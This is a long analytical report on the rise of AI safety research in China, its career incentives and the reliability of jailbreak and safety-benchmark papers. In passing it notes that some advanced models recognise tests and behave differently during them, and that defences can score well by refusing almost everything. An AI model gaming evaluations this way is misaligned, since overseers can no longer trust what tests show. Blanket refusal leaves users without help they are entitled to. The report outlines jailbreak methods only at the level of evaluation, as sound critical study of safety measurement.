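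Similarity to a call mattered much more than money in the raw data too. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of the 80th percentile.

These estimates may overstate scientists' reluctance. NIH staff use targeted calls partly to fund subjects with no active grants, and scientists may have had good reasons to avoid some of those subjects. But Congress often asks for research on particular diseases, and those requests may favour subjects that scientists already find promising, which would bias the estimates in the other direction.

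According to the published abstract, the extra costs of targeted grants may still be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. But ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports in its summary of the working paper that the grants increased publications by 16% to 24% without improving their quality, and that many researchers returned to their earlier interests when the money ended.

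There appears to be no Chinese estimate of this kind, although *Guiding science in China* (Kennedy, 2025) describes how Chinese policymakers have recently stepped up their efforts to steer science towards national priorities. NSFC could produce an estimate from its own records by comparing the text of its calls with the earlier papers of everyone eligible, then checking who applied. The 2023 alignment call would be too small to use alone, but NSFC issues many others, and each gives academics a choice between keeping their current research topic and changing it for funding.

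### How far AI researchers have to move

Much of the cost in biomedicine comes from equipment, since one piece often costs more than $100,000. AI researchers can use the same graphics cards for almost any subject, and many of their skills transfer too. Someone who has spent years fooling image classifiers can attack chatbots with much the same techniques. Someone trained in reinforcement learning knows the algorithms that developers use to train a model on human preferences. Both still have to learn how language models behave, but that might take months instead of years.

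Word-based measures would probably exaggerate such a move. "Jailbreak" was a rare word in AI abstracts before 2023, so a researcher who began to use it would seem to have moved far from their earlier work, even if the mathematics was the same. A fair estimate for AI would need to compare papers' methods and subjects separately.

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. Its main data covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, and the pattern held across fields, career stages and funding contexts. According to Nature Asia, papers further from a researcher's previous work were also harder to publish.

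The same research looked at the pandemic, which is the best parallel to the arrival of ChatGPT. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because demand for them was high, but researchers whose earlier work was far from the topic benefited much less. If safety became popular in the same way, researchers already working on something close to it would gain the most. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggests that changes in journals' preferences or the timing of rewards could explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also thinks the research paid too little attention to the benefits of changing topics.

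Rewards for output can make academics less willing to change subjects, because learning a new one takes time they could spend writing papers. Professor Gao, who published 279 papers in one crystallography journal, is an extreme case. Times Higher Education's *Chinese scholars ‘win up to £127,000’ for papers in top journals* quotes Quan and colleagues as explaining that long-term projects would have brought Gao fewer awards.

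The distance between fields matters for the hypothetical researcher from earlier, who takes four months over each paper and has six years to earn tenure. After moving to safety, this researcher would need an acceptance rate above the usual 25% to make up for the time spent learning the new field.

| Time spent learning the subject | Submissions left | Acceptance rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
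| None | 18 | 25% |
| 2 months | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 6 months | 16.5 | 27.3% |
| 1 year | 15 | 30% |
| 2 years | 12 | 37.5% |

Suppose reviewers accept 28% of safety papers, a slightly higher rate than for other papers. That advantage should be enough to attract a specialist in adversarial images who needs two months to start on jailbreaks, but not a specialist in image generation who would need a year to learn interpretability. It would therefore bring many people into research on attacking chatbots and few into research on how chatbots work internally, even though no rule favours attacks. Tenured researchers have more time to learn, so they should be more willing to switch to topics that take longer to learn.

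Researchers could use public papers to test whether career rewards are behind the growth in safety research. If so, most newcomers should have chosen the safety topics closest to their earlier work, and untenured researchers should have stayed closer to it than tenured ones. The first pattern alone would not be convincing, because people also prefer subjects they already understand.

It is also harder to tell why researchers switched subjects when switching is easy. Researchers need a strong motive to take up a subject that requires four times their usual funding, and a large grant is an obvious candidate. But if the switch takes only two months, a slightly better chance of getting a paper into NeurIPS is enough, as is curiosity about ChatGPT, a worrying conversation with a colleague, or a student who wants to try something new.

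AI researchers can leave safety research as easily as they enter it. Biomedical scientists often returned to their old subjects when a targeted grant ended, even after a difficult move. An AI researcher who came to safety because its papers were easy to publish could be working on something else by the next conference deadline.

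## What researchers say about their motives

Researchers can change subject so easily that their publication records are little evidence of why they did. Few Chinese researchers have publicly explained their reasons, and the clearest explanation contradicts the claim about research topics.

### Fu Jie's account

In January 2024 Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research. He worked on interpretability and couldn't get enough funding for it, especially from companies. He said that many researchers relied on "self-motivation" or volunteered their time, and that his own work "doesn't necessarily guarantee a reward career-wise".

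If academic rewards were drawing people into AI safety, someone already in the field should have noticed them. Fu, a safety specialist, was not managing to spend a third of his time on safety. Two months earlier, Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics had signed an international call for a third of AI research funding to go to safety.

The interview came out the day before NSFC began accepting applications for its first alignment grants. The field has also grown since. If everyone active at the time had kept publishing at the same rate, they would account for only about a quarter of the frontier safety papers that Chinese researchers published in April 2026. Newcomers may have had quite different reasons for entering the field. Fu's subject was also slower than most, and someone who wrote jailbreak papers at a mainland university might have been more optimistic about their career.

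Fu's testimony supports the incentive account in one respect, because he expected his colleagues to respond to rewards, though he didn't yet see any for safety work. He thought more researchers would take up safety only if they had career opportunities and funding, and knew that it "won't hold their careers back".

### What mainland scientists have said

No mainland safety researcher seems to have discussed career rewards as openly since then. The closest example is from July 2026, when Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, spoke in China with a professor who had many safety papers. Labenz asked whether colleagues shared estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said they didn't and seemed surprised that Americans did. The professor said they didn't read *AI 2027* either, calling the American scenario about the arrival of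 superhuman AI too political.

This is weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned about risk, since an engineer can care about bridge safety without mentioning the odds of a collapse in casual conversation. Labenz also promised everyone anonymity, so other people can't ask the professor what motivated the papers.

Senior scientists have said more under their own names. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the blog Logogram, follows three of them over several years. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and was unsure whether they would be "angels or devils". In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Both pieces came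 before ChatGPT and NSFC's alignment grants, so those grants can't explain Huang's interest.

Huang's concern about safety came early and appears sincere, but his academy has not become a major producer of safety research. Shanghai AI Lab has, under Zhou Bowen, who began speaking publicly about safety more recently. The lab's later decision to put people and money into the subject did more for its output than Huang's concern did for his academy's.

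Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argued in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI systems while those systems were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security technology, and Logogram notes that this gives Zhang a reason to emphasise the problem. Unlike a publication target, this incentive would push Zhang towards tools that customers will buy.

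Logogram also considers it plausible that some experts comment on safety, or even publish papers about it, to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and considers this more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. But most of the statements were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so impressing foreigners was probably not their main purpose. Political limits also make motives harder to judge, because scientists rarely contradict the Party in public, though they have considerable freedom before it settles on a position.

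Researchers who sincerely worry about AI may still choose their work for other reasons. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models quickly. Liu expected AI to match his work within a year and feared a future in which a few companies control the best systems. He kept going because he thought other companies would end his career anyway if he slowed down. A university researcher could reason the same way about jailbreak papers and honestly report both worry about AI and a need to publish.

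### What commentators saw and what they inferred

At the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub, Labenz saw Chinese researchers present Western safety groups as their inspiration. Labenz inferred from meetings with professors that they were conventional people who had advanced through academia step by step and tried not to seem too strange. That may be right, but Labenz admitted not knowing exactly how Chinese academic careers work, and thought American professors were much the same.

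Labenz also suggested that Chinese academia had taken up safety quickly because the country's top leaders had signaled its importance. The main evidence was a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping said that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances. The speech came too late to explain the rise in safety papers. The Communist Party's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024 is a more plausible explanation, since the monthly number of safety papers doubled over the following year.

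Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has a master's degree from Peking University, according to the Endowment's profile. Corvino's October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which EconoTimes summarised, argues that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" because China has little philanthropy for them and few full-time posts.

Part of this can be checked against Chinese law, which requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and requires money for a temporary project to pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino infers that established institutions have an advantage. If Corvino is right, this supports the claim about method more than the claim about topic, because a shortage of money outside universities keeps safety researchers inside them but doesn't give anyone a reason to choose safety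 over chip design.

In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a follow-up to *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, Jacques Thibodeau reported that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression was that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The Zhipu and Tencent statements come from company leaders, who don't face promotion committees, so they are weak evidence of why a professor in Wuhan or Shanghai studies alignment.

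### Interviews about pressure to publish

Researchers have spoken more frankly about their careers in anonymous interviews. Between May 2021 and April 2022, the sociologist Zhang Xinqu interviewed 30 faculty members and five students in the natural sciences at three elite universities. Zhang and the criminologist Wang Peng combined the interviews with policy documents, internal university papers and news articles.

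They traced the pressure to the Double First-Class Initiative, which gives selected universities extra money and may remove those that perform poorly. Universities passed the pressure on by letting departments set high promotion criteria. *Research misconduct in China an ever increasing worry* (2024), a post on Edzard Ernst's blog, quotes their conclusion that this pushed people "who wish to survive" to separate their daily research from ethical norms. The interviews began more than a year after the government told universities to stop counting papers, so the order had not removed the pressure, at least at these universities.

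*The Chinese Dilemma of Research Misconduct* reports interviews with 14 faculty members at two leading universities in Shanghai. They described plagiarism, invented data and unethical authorship. The study lists several causes, including performance-driven evaluation, hierarchical management, cultural norms and gaps in regulation.

Critics called the first sample too small for reliable conclusions, and the second is even smaller. Even if 14 academics were chosen at random, there would be a 23% chance that none of them had an experience shared by one academic in ten. Interviews like these can show that a kind of pressure exists, but not how common it is.

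Blaming the promotion system for fabricated data gives researchers an excuse, so these interviewees may have exaggerated the pressure. Deciding to invent data is also very different from deciding to study chatbots, which needs no excuse. The studies show that some Chinese academics feel enough pressure to change how they work, but not that it changes what they choose to study.

### Six other explanations

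Each of the usual alternatives to academic rewards makes at least one prediction that the incentive account doesn't.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Researchers stay in safety when its papers become harder to publish, and send findings to companies even when they can't publish them |
| Scientific interest | Surges follow surprising behaviour in new models, among tenured and untenured researchers alike |
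| Low computing needs | Groups short of chips move into safety first, and leave when they get more |
| Regulatory demand | Growth follows new rules and concentrates on the risks they list |
| Foreign collaboration | Newcomers had foreign co-authors or visits before their first safety paper |
| Job prospects | Students move before professors, towards skills that companies advertise for |

Huang's early writing gives some support to the idea that concern about risk motivates researchers. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and Western, which counts against this idea. But most of those people don't write safety papers, and a few hundred worried scientists would be enough for a field this small. Fu thought awareness of safety had risen "noticeably" among Chinese AI researchers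 during 2023.

It is hard to tell in conversation whether researchers are motivated by concern or curiosity, because an unsolved problem can be both alarming and interesting. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, may offer a clue. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he describes Chinese AI researchers as less interested in when AGI will arrive than in practical applications. If safety researchers share that preference, they should prefer building tools to devising attacks. If they mostly published attacks instead, that would suggest that something else was influencing their choices, most likely conference reviewing or promotion rules.

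Regulation creates demand for testing. According to Lawfare, companies seeking approval for a chatbot must pass content safety tests, document where their training data came from, and file emergency plans. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes another source of demand, a government-linked research academy that invited companies to register for its tests. But this demand falls on companies, and reaches a professor only if someone asks for help. And while a regulator's list of content risks could explain a new set of politically sensitive questions, it would hardly explain a study of whether models copy themselves to other computers.

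Limited computing power is one possible reason for university researchers to choose safety work, since a group without enough to train a large model can still study ways to attack one. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI industry that is building around its shortage of computing power. No safety researcher quoted here gives this as a reason, but researchers who never considered training a large model may not think to mention it.

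Foreign ideas about AI safety reach China through both academic contact and the media. Fu had seen more chances to work with scholars abroad, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University where researchers from the American organisation Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared rules for advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* analyses more than 60 mainland media sources on four Western essays and finds credible summaries that often leave out US-China competition and Party control. A student could get a research topic from such a summary, but that would not explain why the student chose safety over the many other subjects that reach China the same way.

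Job prospects look like the weakest of the six motives, at least for jobs in safety itself. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each main Chinese AI company has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Ten such companies would employ 50 to 100 people. They run a Chinese safety community and are looking for donations, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach courses that company staff attend. A safety paper at a class A conference may still help a student get an ordinary engineering job, in which case the venue matters more than the subject.

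### Why testimony misleads in both directions

Researchers may understate career motives because curiosity and public spirit sound better than a promotion target. They may also not know how much career incentives shaped their interests. A doctoral student whose supervisor approves only jailbreak projects may come to find jailbreaks fascinating and, five years later, sincerely describe that interest as a motive.

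Rewards can change the mix of subjects in a field without influencing anyone's choice of subject. Suppose that 100 new assistant professors all choose their subjects out of curiosity. Of these, 20 choose safety and 80 choose something else. If universities promote 60% of the safety researchers and 40% of the others, 12 safety researchers and 32 others remain, and safety's share has risen from 20% to 27%. An interviewer who met the 12 safety researchers would find no career motive, even though promotion decisions caused the whole increase.

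Outside commentators are prone to the opposite mistake of overstating incentives. They can read a promotion rule or a nonprofit law but can't see curiosity, so they tend to explain the research by the rule. Many also compare Chinese professors with the Americans who took up AI safety when it was a fringe subject with hardly any jobs. Almost any professor, including most American ones, looks careerist by that comparison.

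There appears to be no survey of Chinese safety researchers' motives. A list experiment would make such a survey less embarrassing to answer. Half the respondents would see four reasons for choosing their subject, such as curiosity or a colleague's advice, and the other half would see the same four plus "it would help my promotion". Respondents would report only how many reasons applied to them, so nobody would have to state a career motive directly. If the first group averaged 2.1 reasons and the second 2.5, the difference would imply that about 40% of researchers had a career motive.

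The method needs many respondents. With 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so an estimate of 40% could reflect a true figure anywhere from 20% to 60%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 people in total, probably a large share of everyone who has written a Chinese frontier safety paper. The method also couldn't detect motives that researchers don't recognise in themselves, or the effect of promotion decisions on which researchers remain to be surveyed.

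## Whether published methods hold up when tested again

Several groups have retested published attacks on chatbots, the software that scores those attacks, and benchmarks. They found that many published scores are a poor guide to how safe a model is.

### The usual form of a safety paper

Suppose a doctoral student has found a new way to jailbreak chatbots. Her paper will probably have four parts:

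1. a method, in this case a program that rewords a harmful request until a model answers it;
2. a fixed test set of 100 harmful requests that earlier papers also used;
3. an automatic grader, usually a second language model, that marks each answer as harmful or harmless, because reading thousands of answers would take her weeks;
4. a better score than earlier methods, such as harmful answers to 60 of the 100 requests when the previous best was 50.

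Researchers call the 60% an attack success rate. A paper on a defence has the same parts, except that its author wants the rate to fall. A benchmark paper contributes a new test set, and its main result is a table that ranks well-known models.

Reviewers can see at once that 60 beats 50, and the student can finish in a few months.

### Small test sets

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use just part of one, sometimes as few as 40 requests. An attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests could have a true success rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. The uncertainty is larger with 100 requests, so the student's ten-point lead could easily be luck.

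Conferences can make this worse by selecting the highest scores. Imagine that 20 groups each invent an attack with a true success rate of 50%, and each tests it on 100 different requests. Even if nobody cheats, the best of the 20 will report about 59% by chance. If reviewers accept only that paper, the published score is about nine points too high, and a second test will probably score around 50%.

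Technical choices that papers often don't report can affect results as much as chance does. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model in several reasonable ways, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

Some of the requests labelled harmful are also harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten under "political activities", only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that gives the dating advice gets a worse score even though it has done nothing unsafe.

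### Graders that see harm where there is none

A larger test set reduces the effect of luck but does nothing about a grader's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for these. Let a be the true success rate of an attack, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the measured rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

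Suppose the student's attack really works on 10% of requests. The grader recognises 90% of the successes but also flags 20% of the failures, perhaps because the attack produces strange text that looks sinister. The measured rate is

0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 9% + 18% = 27%.

Two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. Suppose an older attack also works on 10% of requests but produces ordinary text, and the grader mistakes only 5% of its failures for successes. Its measured success rate is 13.5%, so the new attack looks twice as effective as the old one, although they are equally effective.

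The problem grows when an attack makes several attempts at each request and counts a success if any answer passes, because every attempt gives the grader another chance to be wrong. The table gives the measured success rate against a perfectly safe model, one that never produces a harmful answer:

| Failures the grader wrongly flags | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
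| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% |

These figures assume that mistakes are independent. A grader that classifies one refusal correctly will usually classify similar ones correctly too, so the real inflation should be smaller.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits graders using 6,642 human-labelled answers that four models had given under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, four graders from the research literature did only slightly better than chance. Attacks that try a request many times benefited most from the graders' mistakes.

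"Slightly better than chance" exaggerates how bad these graders are in general, because the researchers labelled only answers that another grader had already marked as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which almost any grader gets right. The finding is still serious for published attack success rates, since they are calculated from flagged answers. The researchers also counted instructions that would fail in practice as harmful if the answer was an attempt to comply, which favoured the attacks.

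Results also depend on the choice of grader. Beyer and colleagues had two popular graders score 5.27 million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. A researcher under pressure to beat an earlier score could try both and report the more flattering result without inventing any data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) had 11 graders choose the safer of two sources and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their choices by up to 98%.

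Graders can also miss real harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked 600 attempted jailbreaks by hand and found that its grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those rates held everywhere, the grader would overstate the success rate of attacks that work less than about 9% of the time and understate the rest. A true rate of 1% would appear as 3%, making very safe models look worse than they are, while a true rate of 50% would appear as 39%, making weak models look better.

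### What counts as a success

Two papers that report an "attack success rate" can be measuring different things. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that success may mean that the model didn't refuse, that it broke a policy, that its answer would help someone do harm, or that someone completed the task. The rate may also be the percentage of single answers that succeed, or the percentage of requests that succeed at least once in several attempts. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, found no agreed way to measure the rate.

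Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a leading rival. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

They also tested plain requests, with no jailbreak, giving them as many attempts as a jailbreak usually gets. On one older model, 83% of requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The two figures come from different graders, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts rather than clever methods.

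### Why defences are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, are more pessimistic. Their position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* compares six research areas, including jailbreaks and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, with older work on image classifiers. It contains no new measurements.

In older work on image classifiers, researchers could limit how much an attacker changed a picture, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Even so, ten years of research left the problem largely unsolved, and many tests of defences lacked rigour. With language models, an attacker can write anything, nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", and companies may change a model without announcing it. Rando and colleagues point to later studies showing that some defences were weaker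 than the original tests had indicated.

Papers can overstate how well a defence works if the grader resembles the defence. Suppose a filter and a grader are similar language models, and neither detects a harmful answer written as a poem. The filter lets the poem through, the grader marks it as harmless, and the defence gets a near-perfect score. A defence can also score well by refusing almost everything. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers don't check for this by testing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

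An attack paper needs to show some real failures, which a reader can check by looking at the answers, while a defence paper needs to show that failures are rare. If a defence blocks all 50 requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, a chatbot that received 10,000 such requests a day might give almost 600 harmful answers.

This complicates the method claim. If Chinese researchers do publish more attacks than defences, one reason may be that a sound attack paper is easier to write, whatever a university's promotion rules. A tenure deadline would strengthen this existing preference for attack papers.

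Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better than older ones, but they see little progress against the strongest attacks.

### What benchmark scores measure

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, compared safety benchmark scores with general ability across dozens of models. They found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model. A benchmark's author might not notice the problem, because it seems plausible that the most advanced models would score highest.

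Larger reviews followed. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which applies a similar audit to claims about what models can do, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from top conferences in 2025 and recommended eight improvements. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, went through 210 benchmarks on safety alone:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
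|---|---|---|
| Cover only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Score mainly by pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Use fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Test a single exchange, not a conversation | 143 | 68% |
| Specify which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |

Yu and colleagues coded these by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative. Several of the features exist for good reasons. Fixed data, for example, lets a later paper compare its results with an earlier one. But developers can train on a fixed test once it is public, and pass-or-fail scoring treats a rude joke and a working bomb design as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm.

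Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run 31 safety benchmarks published between late 2022 and late 2024. Twelve worked as supplied, nine worked after repairs, and three still failed after four hours of effort. The other seven had no code to run. If researchers repair a benchmark's code in different ways, they may be running different tests under the same name.

Benchmarks with a prominent author attracted more citations (a correlation of 0.71), as did those with code that ran. Code quality made no detectable difference to citations. Researchers who want citations therefore have good reason to make their code run, but much less reason to make it easy to maintain.

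### SafetyBench

The best-documented Chinese example is *SafetyBench*, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) built at Tsinghua University with partners elsewhere. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, in seven categories such as mental health, illegal activities, and privacy and property. About 2,000 questions came from exams, many of them for middle schools. ChatGPT wrote about 3,500, which people then checked, and the rest came from existing datasets.

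SafetyBench scores a model by its share of correct answers, so it needs no grader and avoids grader error. It also has enough questions that luck has little effect on the score. Random guessing gets 37%, while GPT-4 got 89%, about nine or ten points more than the next model.

Zhang and colleagues left out politically sensitive topics because the right answers might differ between Chinese and English settings. That makes sense for a bilingual test that researchers abroad can use. But a Chinese company preparing for the internet regulator's test, which covers such topics, would need another source of questions on them.

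The checking was careful but gave GPT-4 a small advantage. People rechecked every question where GPT-4 disagreed with the expected answer. Where it agreed, they checked only a sample of 100 and found 97 correct. Errors that counted against GPT-4 were therefore more likely to be fixed than errors in its favour. This could have raised its score by about three points, too few to explain its lead.

Whether a model that picks the right option also behaves safely is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues took 70 difficult questions, rewrote them as ordinary requests and judged the replies of six models by hand. The models' scores on the original questions had a correlation of 0.91 with how often they replied safely to open requests. Few benchmark papers include a check like this, but with six models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. The scores also exaggerated the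 differences in behaviour:

| Model | Correct answers | Safe replies to open requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 91% |
| Baichuan2-chat-13B | 60% | 89% |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 23% | 76% |

General ability may explain much of the correlation, as *Safetywashing* would predict. Zhang and colleagues trace some of GPT-4's mistakes to unfamiliar expressions such as "sugar mama", so a model could improve its safety score by learning more vocabulary.

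Tests of safety knowledge and safety behaviour can rank models differently, as they did with two small open models. On SafetyBench's English questions, Vicuna-7B scored 63% and Llama 2-chat-7B scored 59%. But in the comparison of jailbreaks that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, Llama 2 did better, answering 31% of the supposedly harmful requests while Vicuna answered 52%. Neither test settles which model is safer, because some of those requests were harmless and Llama 2 narrowly overtook Vicuna on SafetyBench when both saw five worked examples first. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes SafetyBench as a test of whether a model understands safety, best used alongside tests of how it behaves under attack.

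Zhang and colleagues thank NSFC for a key project and a Distinguished Young Scholars award. Their paper appeared three months before NSFC first mentioned alignment in a funding call, so that call can't have prompted it. State money and a talent title supported this safety work without a dedicated safety programme.

### SALAD-Bench and the problem of upkeep

Less than six months after SafetyBench, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab released *SALAD-Bench* (2024). They argued that new models already gave safe answers to about 99% of traditional harmful questions, which would mean those questions could no longer distinguish one model from another.

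SALAD-Bench therefore turns a set of basic questions into several others, including one of multiple-choice questions, like SafetyBench, and one that adds attacks to make the questions harder. The attacks make the test more like the way people misuse chatbots. But open answers need a grader, which brings back the risk of false positives, and the attacks will become less effective as developers train against them.

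Benchmarks go out of date quickly everywhere, not only in China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers introduce benchmarks, raise scores on them, game them and finally saturate them. It adds that some advanced models can now recognise a test and behave differently during it, which no fixed set of questions can prevent.

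Replacing a benchmark's questions every few months could keep it useful. Zhang and colleagues promised a continually updated leaderboard for SafetyBench. But new questions for an old benchmark rarely make a new paper, and under the venue rules only papers count. A researcher with a tenure deadline therefore has more reason to release another benchmark under another name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and criticises their weak governance. It also argues that different benchmarks often use the same name for scores calculated in different ways.

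### Whether Chinese papers are less reliable

None of these reviews measures whether papers from China hold up less often than others. Chu and colleagues come closest, comparing the code quality of benchmarks by region and finding no significant difference (p = 0.274). But they had only 31 benchmarks and grouped China with the rest of Asia and Oceania, and a benchmark with good code may still not be a valid test.

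They also found no difference in code quality between benchmarks from leading conferences and those that were still preprints or workshop papers, so peer review apparently did not select for better code. Benchmarks with an author from a company did not have better code either, although company researchers don't face promotion committees.

Companies rely on the same small public test sets to compare their results with academic work. Beyer and colleagues calculate that some key results from one leading AI company would have been statistically inconclusive on public data alone.

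Chinese promotion rules therefore can't be the only cause of these faults. Conference reviewing is a more likely cause, because a higher score on a familiar test helps researchers everywhere get papers accepted. Beyer and colleagues, who work in Germany and Canada, complain that academia gives too little credit for maintaining shared testing software, and researchers in China could make the same complaint.

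Chinese rules might still make the faults more common. The fall in high-quality papers under the tenure track is what we would expect if people were cutting corners. To check this in safety research, someone could take random samples of Chinese and foreign papers from the same conferences and retest them. If 60% of the foreign results and 45% of the Chinese ones held up, the study would need about 170 papers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chu and colleagues spent over 220 hours on 27 sets of code, or about eight hours each. At that rate, the comparison would take one person roughly a year and a half.

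### What cheap tests are good for

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Testing language models is expensive, and larger test sets would exclude university groups with little computing power. With small test sets, a student can try an idea in days. If an attack succeeds on nearly all of 50 requests, testing it on 5,000 is unnecessary to show that it works. Other fields, such as image generation, have advanced quickly with flawed measures.

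This is a good argument for using small tests to find failures. If a model mishandles 5% of a certain kind of request, a test with 50 such requests has a 92% chance of exposing the problem. Someone can then confirm that the answer is harmful, and the developer has something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism because it doesn't depend on a success rate. The argument is much weaker for papers that rank models or attacks by a few percentage points, or that present a defence as safe.

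Building tests that need few resources also trains people. A student who builds a flawed benchmark learns how models fail and how grading goes wrong, and may build a better one later. In a young field with few senior researchers, this training could be more useful than the benchmark.

Some of the fixes also take little time. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone with a new attack or defence should check about 100 of the grader's decisions by hand, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. They want conferences to require such steps and reviewers to reject papers that skip them. Chinese universities already reward acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML, so stricter rules at those conferences would change what Chinese researchers have to do, even if no Chinese university changed its own rules.

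## What companies have taken from university work

A safety method may never be used in a public chatbot, even if it passes every retest. Companies' technical reports, code and author lists show some of what they have taken from universities. A citation is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that someone at the company knew of the work. Using the work to test a model is stronger evidence, and using it in training is stronger still. The strongest evidence is its use in a product, such as a filter that checks every answer.

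Joint authorship is hard to place on this scale because it shows that a company let its staff work on a problem, but not that it used the result.

| University work | Company | Strongest documented trace |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University | Baichuan | Used as a test, in adapted form |
| Safe RLHF, a training method from Peking University | Baichuan | Shared authors |
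| DPO, a training method from Stanford University | Baichuan | Used in training |
| S-Eval, a safety benchmark from Zhejiang University and Alibaba | An unnamed partner | Used as a test |
| A security framework for AI agents from Tsinghua and Ant Group | Ant Group | Joint authorship |
| Trials by Tsinghua and Nankai researchers | Zhipu | Help with testing one model |

Three of the six cases involve Baichuan, a Beijing start-up much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. It has described its training in unusual detail and listed its academic partners as authors.

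### How Safe RLHF works

The usual way to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A "reward model" learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that this model scores highly.

The comparison is awkward when a question is dangerous. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a person who has to pick the better answer must somehow weigh one quality against the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements:

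1. Paid annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
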